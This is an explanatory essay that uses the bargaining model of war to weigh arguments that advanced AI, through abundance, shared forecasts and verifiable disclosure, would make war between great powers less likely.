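# Would advanced AI make war between great powers less likely?

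## Why states fight when a deal would cost less

In the study of war, a power is a state, or an actor of comparable strength, that can fight a major war. Some researchers and leaders of AI companies argue that advanced AI would make wars between powers rarer. The AI they have in mind is at least artificial general intelligence (AGI), which does most intellectual work at least as well as people, and often superintelligence, which far exceeds people in nearly every field.

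People who think advanced AI would make war less likely offer five main arguments. AI could create so much wealth that little would be left worth fighting over. It could let rivals find out who is stronger without fighting. It could make agreements enforceable, because cheating would be easy to detect and punish. It could tie economies together so tightly that even the winner of a war would end up worse off. And it could favour the defender, or at least leave every nuclear power able to retaliate devastatingly against an attack.

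Each of these claims is as much about the causes of war as about AI, so judging them requires an account of those causes. Political scientists most often use the bargaining model of war, which treats war as a failure to reach a deal that both sides would have preferred to fighting.

### The bargaining range

*Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), gives the standard statement of the model. The puzzle is that war destroys lives and wealth whoever wins, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the fighting produces and keep what it consumed. The attacker's expected gain does not explain a war, since the other side could have handed over most of that gain in advance. The lack of a world government to stop states from using force also does little to explain it, since nothing stops them from settling either.

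Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a good worth 1, and the winner of a war takes all of it. A wins with probability *p*. War costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*, so A's expected payoff from fighting is *p* − *a* and B's is 1 − *p* − *b*. A prefers any peaceful share larger than *p* − *a*. B prefers peace if its own share exceeds 1 − *p* − *b*, which means that A's share is less than *p* + *b*. Both states therefore prefer peace to war under any division that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. These divisions form the bargaining range. Its width is *a* + *b*, so it exists whenever war costs either state anything.

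Suppose states A and B dispute a good worth 100, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than war would.

A peaceful deal need not be fair. The range of deals both sides prefer to war lies around *p*, so the stronger side gets the larger share because it is stronger, and if *p* changes, the range changes too.

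Fearon also measures the costs *a* and *b* relative to the value of the thing in dispute. He notes that two states with little to win from each other have high costs in this sense, even if a war would do them little damage. If the good in the example were worth 50 instead of 100, and the damage stayed at 10 each, the costs would double from 0.1 to 0.2 of the good's value, and the range would widen from 0.5–0.7 of the good to 0.4–0.8.

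If the model is right, war should be rare, and it is rarer than histories of famous wars suggest. In the Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen*, the economist Christopher Blattman points out that Europe's leaders got through several crises before 1914 without a general war, including a British-French standoff in Sudan in 1898 and Austria's seizure of Bosnia in 1908. The leaders were nationalist and short-sighted during those crises too, so these traits cannot by themselves explain why the crisis of 1914 ended in war.

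### Private information

Private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not, can hide the bargaining range. In the earlier example of the good worth 100, A still puts its chance of winning at 0.6, but B knows something that A does not and puts its own chance at 0.7. A will not take less than 50 and B will not take less than 60, so no division of the 100 can meet their combined demand of 110.

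This is only part of the explanation, because the two states could compare what they know, agree on an estimate and settle. Fearon completes it by arguing that each has a motive to misrepresent what it knows. A state that exaggerates its strength or its willingness to fight may get better terms, and a state that reveals its war plan may ruin the plan. Each state can therefore learn little from the other's words alone. If A asked for less whenever B announced that it was ready to fight, B would announce it every time, ready or not, and A would learn nothing. To be believed, B has to do something that a bluffing state would be reluctant to do, such as mobilising troops, and such acts themselves create a risk of war.

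Two of his cases show this mechanism. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but Berlin had already discounted it. Three days earlier the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. It could not prove its strength to the Russians without revealing how it planned to win, and the Tsar, expecting Japan to back down, conceded too little to avoid war.

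Uncertainty about a rival's resolve can lead to war even when both sides agree on the military odds. A state that does not know how much its rival will accept faces a trade-off, because a bigger demand brings a better deal if the rival yields but also makes war more likely. Unless that state's own costs of war are large, its best demand carries some risk of war. In *The Reasons for Wars*, a survey of the theory, Jackson and Morelli (2009) trace a similar problem to the ability of weak states to pass for strong ones.

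It is unclear how much of the history of war this explains, and Fearon himself had doubts. If hidden military strength mattered a great deal, leaders should sometimes conclude that an opponent who refuses to back down is stronger than they expected. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders revise their views of an opponent's resolve all the time. Better surveillance may therefore do less for peace than hoped, because it is much easier to count missiles by satellite than to measure what a government is prepared to suffer.

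### Promises that no one can enforce

A commitment problem occurs when a deal fails because a party would later gain by breaking it and nothing can make that party keep it. Jackson and Morelli consider this probably the most pervasive reason bargaining fails. It can occur even when neither side has secrets or makes mistakes, as a simple case of shifting power shows. The case follows the logic of Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

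A and B now share a good worth 100 in each of two periods, and whoever wins a war today keeps the good for both periods, 200 in all. A has a 0.8 chance of winning a war today but only a 0.3 chance tomorrow. War costs each side 10 whenever it happens. Both sides know all of this.

If A fights today, it can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150, and B can expect 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30. If they keep the peace, B can give A at most the entire 100 today. Tomorrow B will be the stronger side and could expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from a war, so it will insist on at least 60 and leave A at most 40. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 + 40 = 140 to A, which is less than the 150 it can expect from war, so A attacks.

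Yet a deal that gave A a total of 160 and B a total of 40 would leave each with 10 more than the war does. To carry it out, B would have to hand over 60 tomorrow, when it could keep most of that by threatening to fight. B would gladly promise this today, but A knows that B would break the promise.

A declining state starts a preventive war to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In Fearon's analysis, it does so because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the rival has grown. People usually explain such wars by fear of a future attack instead.

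Powell gives a general condition for this outcome, ignoring discounting of the future. The bargaining surplus is what remains of the total after subtracting what each side could get by fighting now. War follows if the amount the rising side can get by fighting grows from one period to the next by more than this surplus. In the example, the surplus is 200 − 150 − 30 = 20, which equals the two sides' costs of war added together. What B can get by fighting rises from 30 to 60, an increase of 30, which is more than the surplus.

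The condition also implies that B could have bought A off, though barely, if A's chance of winning had fallen only to 0.4, or if it had fallen to 0.3 but war cost each side 15 instead of 10. So a change in power is dangerous when it is large and fast compared with the cost of fighting. A slower change lets the rising state buy off its rival in stages. The rising state can also give away some of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European custom of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, as an example of this.

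Other familiar causes of war are related to this one. If striking first gives an advantage, a state that chooses to negotiate gives up that advantage and so shifts power to its rival. Suppose A wins with probability *p*f if A strikes first and *p*s if B does. Neither side then gains by attacking as long as A's share is between *p*f − *a* and *p*s + *b*. Let the good be worth 100 again, with costs of 10 each, and let A win with probability 0.75 if it attacks and 0.45 if B attacks. A will attack unless it gets at least 65, and B will concede at most 55, so no division is stable. If the defender has the advantage instead, so that A wins with probability 0.5 when it attacks and 0.7 when it defends, any share for A from 40 to 80 is stable. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often caused a war by itself, since the powers of 1914 had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He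 thinks it more likely that such an advantage narrows the range of stable divisions, which makes any other obstacle to a deal more likely to lead to war.

A similar problem arises when the disputed thing is a source of strength. In 1939 Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid.

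Disputes over indivisible goods are a form of commitment problem, not a separate cause of war. If two princes want one throne, they cannot divide it in a way that both prefer to war. Fearon accepted this logic but thought such cases rare, because states can compensate each other with money or other concessions, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. Powell argues that two states could settle even a truly indivisible dispute by a lottery with the same odds as the war, and both would avoid the losses of fighting. The commitment problem is that the loser of the draw could refuse to accept the result and fight anyway.

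Powell adds a reason for war that does not depend on shifting power. Deterrence costs money every year, and a state may prefer fighting one war to paying for deterrence indefinitely. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying permanently ahead of the Soviet Union could drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship, and that the country might then have to consider starting a war at the best available moment.

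More information can make war more likely. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s and made one concession after another. War became more likely as Britain learned that it would rather fight him than satisfy him. Powell uses this case to argue against models in which fully informed states never fight. The cause of a war should also affect how long it lasts. Jackson and Morelli expect a war caused by uncertainty about strength to end fairly soon, because fighting reveals who is stronger, while a war caused by promises that can't be enforced can go on until one side wins or the losses become unbearable.

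The theory of shifting power has some historical support. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But the theory also implies that a rising state should be the last to start a war, since it will be stronger later. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) count Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak and rising states that went to war, so the theory may be wrong about which side will attack.

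### Leaders, errors and other goals

So far we have assumed that A and B each act as a single decision-maker that counts every cost. In reality, leaders decide whether to fight, and they may gain from a war while other people die in it. In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli define a leader's political bias as the leader's share of what the country would gain from a war, divided by the leader's share of what it would lose. A leader with a ratio of 1 weighs war as the country as a whole would.

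If two equal countries each have an even chance of winning 40 or losing 40 in a war, and the war costs each of them 10, each can expect to lose 10 by fighting. But if each has a leader who counts gains double, each leader expects a gain of 10 (0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 40 − 10). Both leaders then want the war, so neither will pay to avoid it or sign a treaty to prevent it, even an enforceable one. If both leaders are unbiased and can make binding agreements, some payment always exists that prevents the war.

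There is evidence that personal stakes affect how politicians vote. *No Kin In The Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2023) compared members of the US Congress who had draft-age sons with members who had daughters of the same age, during the conscription-era wars of the twentieth century. Having a draft-age son made a legislator 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription, and support recovered once the son was too old to serve. Voting on conscription differs from deciding to start a war, but the comparison isolates the effect of a personal stake unusually well.

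Leaders also misjudge. Two staffs with the same information may forecast a war differently because war is hard to predict, and Fearon allows that this difficulty may cause more disagreement about relative strength than secrets do. Institutions can make misjudgment worse. In the Modern War Institute essay, Blattman writes that before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russia's leaders were isolated from bad news and badly underestimated how hard the war would be.

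Some leaders want things they cannot get by dividing a disputed good. In *Why Nations Fight* (2010), Richard Ned Lebow classified the wars of three and a half centuries by motive and found that most arose from a quest for standing or from revenge, and only a minority from security or material interest. He counts standing as a primary or secondary motive in 62 wars and revenge as a motive in another 11. Jackson and Morelli give such motives less weight. They regard wars of pure revenge as rare, and they note that even the Thirty Years' War, despite its fierce religious quarrels, ended in an elaborate bargain over territory and autonomy.

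The disagreement is narrow, because a state can sometimes obtain standing by treaty, and standing is then one more good to bargain over. The model fails only when a state values the fighting itself. If A valued the glory of battle at 25, against damage of 10, its cost *a* would be −15. In the original example, A would then demand at least 75 and B would concede at most 70, so no deal would satisfy both.

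Bargaining can also fail because more than two states are involved. Jackson and Morelli imagine three equal states, any two of which could defeat the third with little loss. Two of them can always do better than a proposed division by combining against the third, so no division is stable, even with full information and binding treaties.

Even a complete list of such failures would not let anyone predict a particular war. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and he compares explaining a single outbreak to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. On this view, a new technology can at most make war more or less likely.

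### Where the arguments about AI enter the model

The arguments from abundance and economic ties both concern *a* and *b*. Abundance would shrink the prize, making the cost of war larger relative to it. Close ties would raise the cost directly, because each side would lose the other's trade as well as its own soldiers. Either change widens the bargaining range, and with a wide range a deal can remain possible despite a good deal of misjudgement and some shifting of power. In the two-period example, costs of 15 each were enough to keep a deal possible.

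If AI let rivals see each other's strength, their two estimates of *p* would converge, and a state might also learn how much its opponent was willing to endure. This transparency would not help A and B in the two-period case, who fight even though they already know every number. They need enforceable agreements, which would let them settle on the split of 160 and 40. Such agreements would also let states use a lottery to settle a dispute over an indivisible good. Neither solution would help when leaders profit from war.

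The argument from defence is that a technology favouring the defender lowers A's chance of winning when A attacks (*p*f) and raises it when B attacks (*p*s), which widens the range. Nuclear retaliation instead raises *a* and *b*, making the cost of a major war larger than almost any prize.

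## The view that abundance would leave little to fight over

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, thinks AI could remove one of the main causes of war by replacing scarcity with what he calls "radical abundance". In a TIME interview by Billy Perrigo, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025), he argued that a world of limited resources ends up zero-sum, meaning one side can gain only what another loses. He called this "a major source of conflict", though not the only one.

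Hassabis expects AI to help scientists develop nuclear fusion, better batteries or new superconductors, which would make clean energy almost free. Any country with a coast could then turn seawater into fresh water, which only fairly rich countries such as Singapore and Israel do today. Cheap energy could also be used to split seawater into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel, and cheap rockets would make it possible to mine asteroids. He expects the infrastructure in space to take decades to build.

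Demis Hassabis has made the claim several times, usually with a qualification. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis* (2025), he said that abundance would remove scarcity of land, materials and energy as a source of trouble, but that "other human foibles" would remain. Fortune (2026) reported that he expected a golden era of discovery in 10 to 15 years. In a conversation at Stanford that Michael McDowell (2026) introduced, he spoke of a "non-zero sum world for the first time in humanity's existence", if people get the technology right. A 2025 TIME profile described his vision as "a new era of peace and abundance", which is bolder than his own wording in these interviews.

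Perrigo objected that land is finite and that whoever mined the asteroids would amass new wealth. Hassabis replied that people would probably still want power, and that politics would have to deal with that. So he is claiming that abundance would remove one large cause of war, which is much easier to defend than the claim that it would end war.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects similar wealth but doubts that it would bring peace. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines a future in which AI has greatly reduced disease, poverty and inequality, but he still sees "no strong reason" to believe that AI would structurally favour peace or democracy, because conflict is adversarial. Unlike a vaccine, which can help everyone who takes it, a better weapon or strategy helps one side against another, and AI can supply both sides. He accepts that economic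 development has tended to go with peace, but calls the trend "very loose".

Even so, Amodei gives abundance a part in his plan for international order. A coalition of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority and would share AI's benefits with countries that support it. Its adversaries would eventually do better by giving up the competition and accepting the same offer. In the bargaining model, this offer is a side payment, which can be larger the more AI produces. But the offer has a commitment problem, because an adversary that gave up competing could not make the coalition keep sharing, and it would know this in advance.

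### How growth could widen the bargaining range

The best form of the argument requires only that wealth grow faster than the value of the things states dispute, even if some scarcity remains.

Suppose states A and B each have wealth of 100 and dispute a province worth 10. A war would destroy 2 percent of each state's wealth. Both are overconfident, so A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.7. A will not accept less than 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6, and B will not accept less than 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5. These demands total 11, which is more than the province is worth, so they fight.

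If both economies grow tenfold while the province stays worth 10, a war that destroys 2 percent of each state's wealth now costs each of them 20, twice what the province is worth. Even a state certain of victory would rather give up the whole province than fight for it, so the two states' overconfidence no longer prevents a deal.

Some AI leaders consider growth on this scale possible. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei suggests that economies could grow by 10 to 20 percent a year for a sustained period. At those rates, an economy would become ten times larger in about 13 to 24 years.

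The example works only if the province's value stays fixed. If it also grows tenfold, to 100, A demands 80 − 20 = 60 and B demands 70 − 20 = 50, and they fight as they did when they were poor. The argument therefore applies only to things whose value grows more slowly than general wealth, as the value of farmland, fishing grounds or oil fields might. An AI economy could be an exception if an invader could seize it at a profit.

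Rich people have less use for another gain, as supporters might add, but they also miss a given sum less when they lose it, so greater wealth would make both the prize of a war and its material damage matter less. Deaths would matter more, because richer and healthier people have more to lose by dying. If AI cured most diseases, as Hassabis hopes, each death in war would take away more years of good life. A government that counted those years would have a stronger reason to settle, though a leader who would suffer little from the war might not count them.

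### Why rich states could still fail to agree

Scarcity explains why two states have a dispute, but not why they fight over it. They could divide even the scarcest good, and they fight when they cannot agree on a division or cannot trust each other to respect it.

Greater wealth does not remove either obstacle if the value of the disputed good and the cost of war grow in proportion. Suppose both are ten times larger in the earlier case, where A attacks because its chance of victory will fall from 0.8 to 0.3. The good is now worth 1,000 in each period and war costs each side 100. A can expect 1,500 from fighting today and at most 1,400 from peace. It still attacks, because the change in power is as large as before relative to the cost of fighting.

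*AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to rapid AI progress, gives an example of how two states could go to war even if both were rich. One state is about to build a superweapon, and its rival considers attacking first. Both might be better off if the rival paid the builder to promise never to use the weapon, but the rival would have no reason to trust that promise, however much it paid.

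The record since 1945 also counts against a simple link between national wealth and restraint. In *Why Nations Still Fight*, Lebow (2025) assembled 88 wars and military interventions from that period and found that the United States had started the most, followed by Russia. By most measures, the United States was the world's largest economy for nearly all of those years. This is weak evidence about war between great powers, because rich countries can afford to send armies abroad and have mostly sent them against weaker opponents, but it does show that a rich country's government can keep finding reasons to use force.

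Lebow also found serious miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of the cases. He thinks leaders often had the information they needed and ignored it. The prospect of greater losses from war deters only leaders who take it into account, and many of the leaders in his cases made no serious estimate of what they would lose.

### Goods that stay scarce

Abundance would also leave some goods as scarce as before. The clearest case is rank, which is a positional good, meaning that its value to its owner depends on having more of it than others do. Only one state can be the leading power, and if every state becomes ten times richer, their order stays the same. Growth can even start new contests over rank if some states grow faster than others.

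Abundance could ease some disputes over land but not others. A state that wants land for food or minerals may accept a substitute, and cheap energy could provide one by making it affordable to irrigate deserts or mine distant deposits. A state that wants a strait, a mountain pass or a buffer around its capital wants that particular place. Cheap grain would not have replaced the Finnish islands that Stalin wanted in 1939. Sacred places are even harder to substitute, because many believers would refuse any price for a site such as the Temple Mount in Jerusalem.

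Other goods become more valuable because of AI. Amodei calls chips and the tools for making them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and he wants democracies to deny them to China. Disputes over Taiwan's chip plants are another example. AI may also keep raising the value of energy for a long time. Hassabis said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he did not see the demand for computing slowing down, because better AI systems have more uses. New electricity could therefore go straight into more computing, and states would still compete for power plants and sites to build them on. Space offers more room than Earth, but the most useful orbits and radio frequencies are limited, and states would have reason to race for the first asteroid mines.

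States need not go to war over things that remain scarce. They can share orbits by treaty and buy access to straits, for example. Abundance makes such bargains easier when the other side will accept payment, because a richer state can offer more. It helps least in disputes over rank and sacred places, where the other side may not accept any payment.

### A larger future as a larger prize

Growth could make control of the world's future more important, even as it makes any one province less so. If AI will soon multiply wealth and military power, whoever leads when that happens may decide how much everyone else receives and which kinds of government survive.

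Amodei predicts very fast economic growth but still sees this contest as urgent, because he fears that a country with a large enough lead in AI could dominate all the others. He compares such a conflict to "a war between humans and mice". He wants democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, because he considers rule by AI-powered dictatorships "too terrible to contemplate". A government in Beijing could accept his growth forecast and still conclude that it must prevent democracies from gaining that advantage.

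The timing makes the problem worse, because the prize includes future wealth while a war today mostly destroys present wealth. Suppose a war would destroy 20 of each power's wealth and the winner would control a future worth 200. Their combined losses of 40 are a fifth of the prize, so bargaining fails only if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1.2. If the future is worth 1,000, the combined losses are only 4 percent of the prize, and bargaining fails once the estimates add up to more than 1.04. Moderate overconfidence that would not prevent a bargain in the first case is therefore enough to cause a war in the second.

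There are two good replies. First, war between nuclear powers could destroy the future as well as the present. If the war in the second case had a one in ten chance of leaving nothing for anyone, bargaining would fail only if the estimates added up to more than about 1.16. This would restore much of the margin. Second, a state may not need most of an enormous future. If a tenth of it would give every citizen a splendid life, the state has little reason to risk that tenth for the rest.

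The reply that everyone would have enough is persuasive for governments that want comfort and safety for their people, but much less persuasive for those that want their religion or political system to prevail everywhere, or that don't trust a stronger rival to leave them any share. The strength of the reply therefore depends largely on what states have wanted from war in the past.

### What past wars were about

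Lebow's research is the most direct attempt to find out. *The Past and Future of War* (2010) describes the method behind the figures in his *Why Nations Fight*. He listed the wars between states from 1648 to 2008 that killed at least 1,000 people in combat and involved at least one great, dominant or rising power. The list has 93 wars and 107 initiators, since several states can start one war. He read historians' accounts, and sometimes original documents, to assign each initiator one or more motives: security, material interest, standing, revenge or "other".

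*Why Nations Fight* counts standing as a motive in 62 cases, security in 19 and material interest in only 8. If the count is right, eliminating quarrels over wealth would have prevented fewer than one in ten of these decisions for war. Lebow's later data on the period since 1945 show a similar pattern. Very few of the 88 uses of force had an identifiable economic motive, and even fewer had one as the main motive. In many of them, the initiator lost money, markets or access to technology.

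Lebow tried to avoid favouring his own theory. He counted any war to preserve territory, independence or a regime as a war for security. He listed both security and standing as motives for Germany and Austria in the First World War, although he thinks standing mattered more.

Lebow's other classification choices make material causes look less important. He puts Hitler's wars against Western Europe, the Balkans and the Soviet Union under "other" because he thinks they defy rational explanation. Hitler wanted farmland and oil in the east, and a researcher who took those aims at face value would list the deadliest war in history under material interest. Lebow also notes that wars of revenge were almost always attempts to recover lost territory. Land was at stake in those wars, even if anger was the motive.

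Studies of what states fought over, rather than why, find that land was central. In *Peace and War* (1991), the political scientist Kalevi Holsti catalogued the issues in 177 wars from 1648 to 1989. Territory was the most common issue for most of that time, though it became less prominent after 1945. John Vasquez regrouped Holsti's issues in *The War Puzzle* (1993) and argued that most wars in every period involved territory in some way. These findings are compatible with Lebow's, because a state can want a province for its taxes, its defensive value or the prestige of winning it. Abundance would make the taxes less desirable, but the state could still want the province for defence or prestige.

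Oil is a narrower test because its value is mainly material. *The Geography of Interstate Resource Wars* (2015), by Francesco Caselli, Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner, compares the distance of oil fields from the borders between pairs of countries with conflicts after the Second World War. Conflict was more likely when one country had oil close to the border. When both had oil, it was more likely if one country's fields were much closer to the border than the other's. This is good evidence that resources matter, because geology determines where the oil is. But the conflicts studied include armed clashes well short of full-scale war, and such clashes are far more common than wars.

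Emily Meierding argues in *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020) that states do not start major wars to acquire oil. She examined a century of conflicts and found, at most, minor sparring over oil fields. An aspiring conqueror would have to pay for invasion and occupation, face retaliation from other states, and persuade oil companies to invest in the seized fields. She reinterprets the wars most often called oil wars, including the war between Bolivia and Paraguay in the 1930s and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990.

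The two studies are reasonably compatible. Oil near a border gives neighbours something to clash over, but the drawbacks that Meierding lists usually keep them from fighting a major war for it. Almost free energy might therefore prevent some border incidents, but it would do much less to prevent a war between great powers.

The invasion of Kuwait also shows the limits of classifying wars by motive, since scholars who know the same history would classify it differently. Lebow considers wealth undoubtedly a major reason for the invasion, while Meierding attributes it mainly to Saddam Hussein's fear that the United States was trying to undermine his regime.

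Lists of wars are also limited evidence because they leave out disputes that states settled without fighting. States may have quarrelled over money as often as over standing, but gone to war over it less often only because money is easier to divide. In that case, abundance would mostly remove disputes that states already know how to settle. Knowing the motive for a war also doesn't tell us what would have happened in a richer world. A king who fought for glory might have sought it in some other way if his nobles had not also wanted land.

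The long decline of war between great powers fits the argument from abundance but does not prove it. Lebow reports that wars involving great powers filled 95 percent of the years between 1500 and 1700, but only 71 percent of the eighteenth century and 29 percent of the period from 1815 to 1914. Europe grew much richer over those centuries, and then some of its richest countries fought the two world wars. Lebow attributes the decline to changing ideas about what war can achieve, especially the recognition that it no longer brings wealth, security or standing. In 2010 he expected wars among the leading powers to become much rarer for this reason. He is less hopeful in his 2025 book, because he finds that the great powers have been slow to learn that war no longer earns them standing.

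### Evidence that would test the argument

If the argument is right, states will lose interest in a resource as it loses value. If solar power and batteries make oil cheap, clashes between neighbours with oil near their borders should decline, and decline faster than clashes between similar neighbours without oil. Researchers could test this with the method of Caselli and his colleagues, without waiting for asteroid mining. Such a decline would support Hassabis's claim about resources. If the clashes continued at the same rate, the neighbours were probably not fighting over oil.

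Territorial disputes between rich states offer another test of the argument. If growth makes land matter less, governments should increasingly sell, share or quietly drop their claims as their countries get richer. Keeping the same claims and spending more on the forces to pursue them would be evidence against the argument.

The best evidence about great powers would come from how they treat AI. Leading states that expected enough for everyone could share chips and models with their rivals and still expect to have enough themselves. So far, the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and Hassabis himself told his Stanford audience that the two countries were in a race, as were the companies. If the restrictions tighten as AI makes both countries richer, control matters more to them than the wealth they could gain by sharing.

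## The view that AI would let rivals see each other's strength

Suppose A and B dispute a good worth 100, and war costs each of them 10. B is either weak, with a 30 percent chance of winning a war, or strong, with a 60 percent chance. B knows which it is, but A knows only that B is weak with probability 0.6. A makes one offer, and B accepts it or fights.

A weak B can expect 30 − 10 = 20 from war, and a strong B can expect 60 − 10 = 50. If A offers 50, B accepts whether weak or strong, and A keeps 50. If A offers 20, a weak B accepts and A keeps 80, but a strong B fights and A can expect 40 − 10 = 30. The low offer gives A an average of 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60, so A makes the low offer, and war breaks out 40 percent of the time.

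If A knew B's strength, it would offer 20 to a weak B and 50 to a strong one, and there would be no war. A would get 68 on average instead of 60. The extra 8 is the average loss that war would have caused, and all of it goes to A, so B has no reason to help A find out.

Even imperfect knowledge of B's strength can help A avoid war. Suppose an AI system classifies B correctly 80 percent of the time, and A offers 50 when the system classifies B as strong and 20 when it classifies B as weak. War then breaks out only when the system classifies a strong B as weak, which happens 0.4 × 0.2 = 8 percent of the time, four-fifths less often than without the system.

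### Shared forecasts

The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes the optimists' case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She thinks most crises escalate because adversaries misread each other's signals, intentions or limits, and she expects AGI to reduce such misreading. In her account, AGI would serve as "cognitive infrastructure" for diplomacy, and leaders would use it to simulate a crisis before acting. They could estimate the economic damage from sanctions, the effects of a blockade on the rival's domestic politics, or the chance that a proxy conflict would spread.

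Kreps proposes that governments and companies build their own simulators and agree on input assumptions, stress tests and output formats, without opening the systems themselves. She considers a single system under United Nations control implausible. She thinks AI's tendency toward uniformity, which critics dislike in writing and art, is an advantage here because rivals with similar forecasts would at least start negotiating from the same estimates.

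AI would help with disagreements that arise because war is hard to predict, even for two general staffs with the same facts. For bargaining, agreeing on the likely outcome matters more than being right about it. If states A and B are dividing something worth 100, both believe A would win a war with probability 0.7, and war would cost each side 10, then both prefer any share for A between 60 and 80 to fighting. They can settle within that range even if A's true chance of winning is only 0.5.

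Shared forecasts help much less when one side knows facts that the other doesn't. In the opening case, A and B could run identical simulators and still disagree, because only B knows what to enter for its own strength. A would also know that B could enter a false figure.

Kreps assumes a moderate level of transparency, in which governments and rival companies can observe test results, the scale of training and the use of computing power. These indicators would show how far a rival's AI has advanced, but they reveal little about its army or its willingness to fight. She also sees that a state that opens up while its rival hides may lose by it, and that China might prefer secrecy. Shared systems could spread the same flawed assumption to every government, and a rare error could grow as it passed through a chain of decisions. Her answer is to increase transparency in small, verifiable steps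 and to have militaries test the systems early. (Her claim that the years before AGI are the most dangerous belongs to the debate about the transition.)

### Revealing only to those who reveal

If a strong B could prove its strength, it might well do so. Game theorists have shown that this often happens, and they call the process unravelling. The strong reveal their strength, and everyone infers that those who stay silent are weak, so everyone's strength becomes known.

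*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) analyses a case in which unravelling fails. Country A does not know whether country B is weak or strong. B also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors sent to assess its army would find out which. Suppose that, in the opening case, A would gain 10 and B would lose 15 if A struck the weak point, while A would lose 12 if it struck the wrong place. Without an inspection, A does not strike, because it would have to guess and would lose 1 on average. After an inspection, it would strike. A strong B that admitted inspectors would therefore end up with 50 − 15 = 35, so it keeps them out and fights for its expected 50.

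DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to let each side make its disclosure depend on what the other has committed to do. Each hands its decisions to a program that can examine the other's program before acting. B's program reveals everything only if A's program is committed to offering the agreed terms and not exploiting the weak point, and A's program offers those terms only if B's reveals everything.

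The terms could be 25 for a weak B and 55 for a strong one. B then gets 5 more in either case than it did without disclosure, and A gets 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 45 = 63 instead of 60. If B's program does not disclose B's strength, A's program makes the old offer of 20, and B gets what it got before. If A writes a program that would exploit the information, B's program withholds it. Neither side gains by backing out, and the two share the 8 previously lost to war.

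Under the general theorem, conditional disclosure makes an outcome an equilibrium if it is feasible and gives each party at least what it could secure if the others punished it while keeping their own secrets from it. These equilibria include outcomes in which nothing is lost to war. Earlier theorems of this kind also required that no party could gain by lying about itself, which in some bargaining problems rules out every efficient outcome. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop that requirement because in their model a party can withhold information but cannot falsify it.

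Two programs that each wait for the other to reveal its strength could simulate one another forever. To prevent this, each program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε at every level of simulation, and a shared random signal makes the programs do so together. The drawback is that a player who cheats can gain up to (1 − ε)^−2 − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2 percent of that payoff when ε is 0.01.

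DiGiovanni and Clifton present their result as an upper limit on cooperation and wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems met its assumptions. Each side must be sure that the program it examines really controls the other side's actions, and examining the program must not reveal the secrets stored in it. To protect those secrets, they suggest putting copies of both sides' AI systems in a sealed computing environment, where the copies could inspect each other completely but pass out only their decisions. If a copy tried to carry out information that the other side had refused to disclose, the environment would delete everything inside it.

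For states, the hardest assumption to meet is that disclosures are true. A secure box can show how B's AI system would negotiate, but the code doesn't reveal how many working submarines B has or how loyal its army is, so someone still has to count the submarines. The theorem also shows only that peaceful equilibria exist. The old outcome, with its 40 percent risk of war, is still an equilibrium, and the two sides may disagree about which of the many peaceful ones to choose.

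### Why states would still hide

In the opening case, the low offer is better for A only if the probability that B is weak is above 0.4. If that probability is 0.3, A offers 50 and there is no war. If A knew that B was weak, it would offer only 20. Perfect transparency would therefore prevent no wars in this case and would leave a weak B with 30 less. A weak B would spend up to 30 on decoys, jamming and false data to avoid that loss.

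Imperfect transparency would raise the risk of war from zero to 14 percent in this example. If A uses the AI system that is right 80 percent of the time, it lowers its offer to 20 whenever the system classifies B as weak. A strong B that is misclassified as weak will fight, which happens 0.7 × 0.2 = 14 percent of the time. Whether AI estimates reduce the risk of war therefore depends on how cautious states were without them.

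AI negotiators would have the same motives as the governments they served. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that information is a strategic asset, so any selfish party has reason to protect its advantage. Silence can still reveal a state's weakness if everyone knows that a strong state would have disclosed its strength, an effect called unravelling. But this works only if a state can prove how strong it is with little expense or risk, and everyone knows it can. A government that refuses inspectors may be weak, or it may be strong and afraid of what else they would see.

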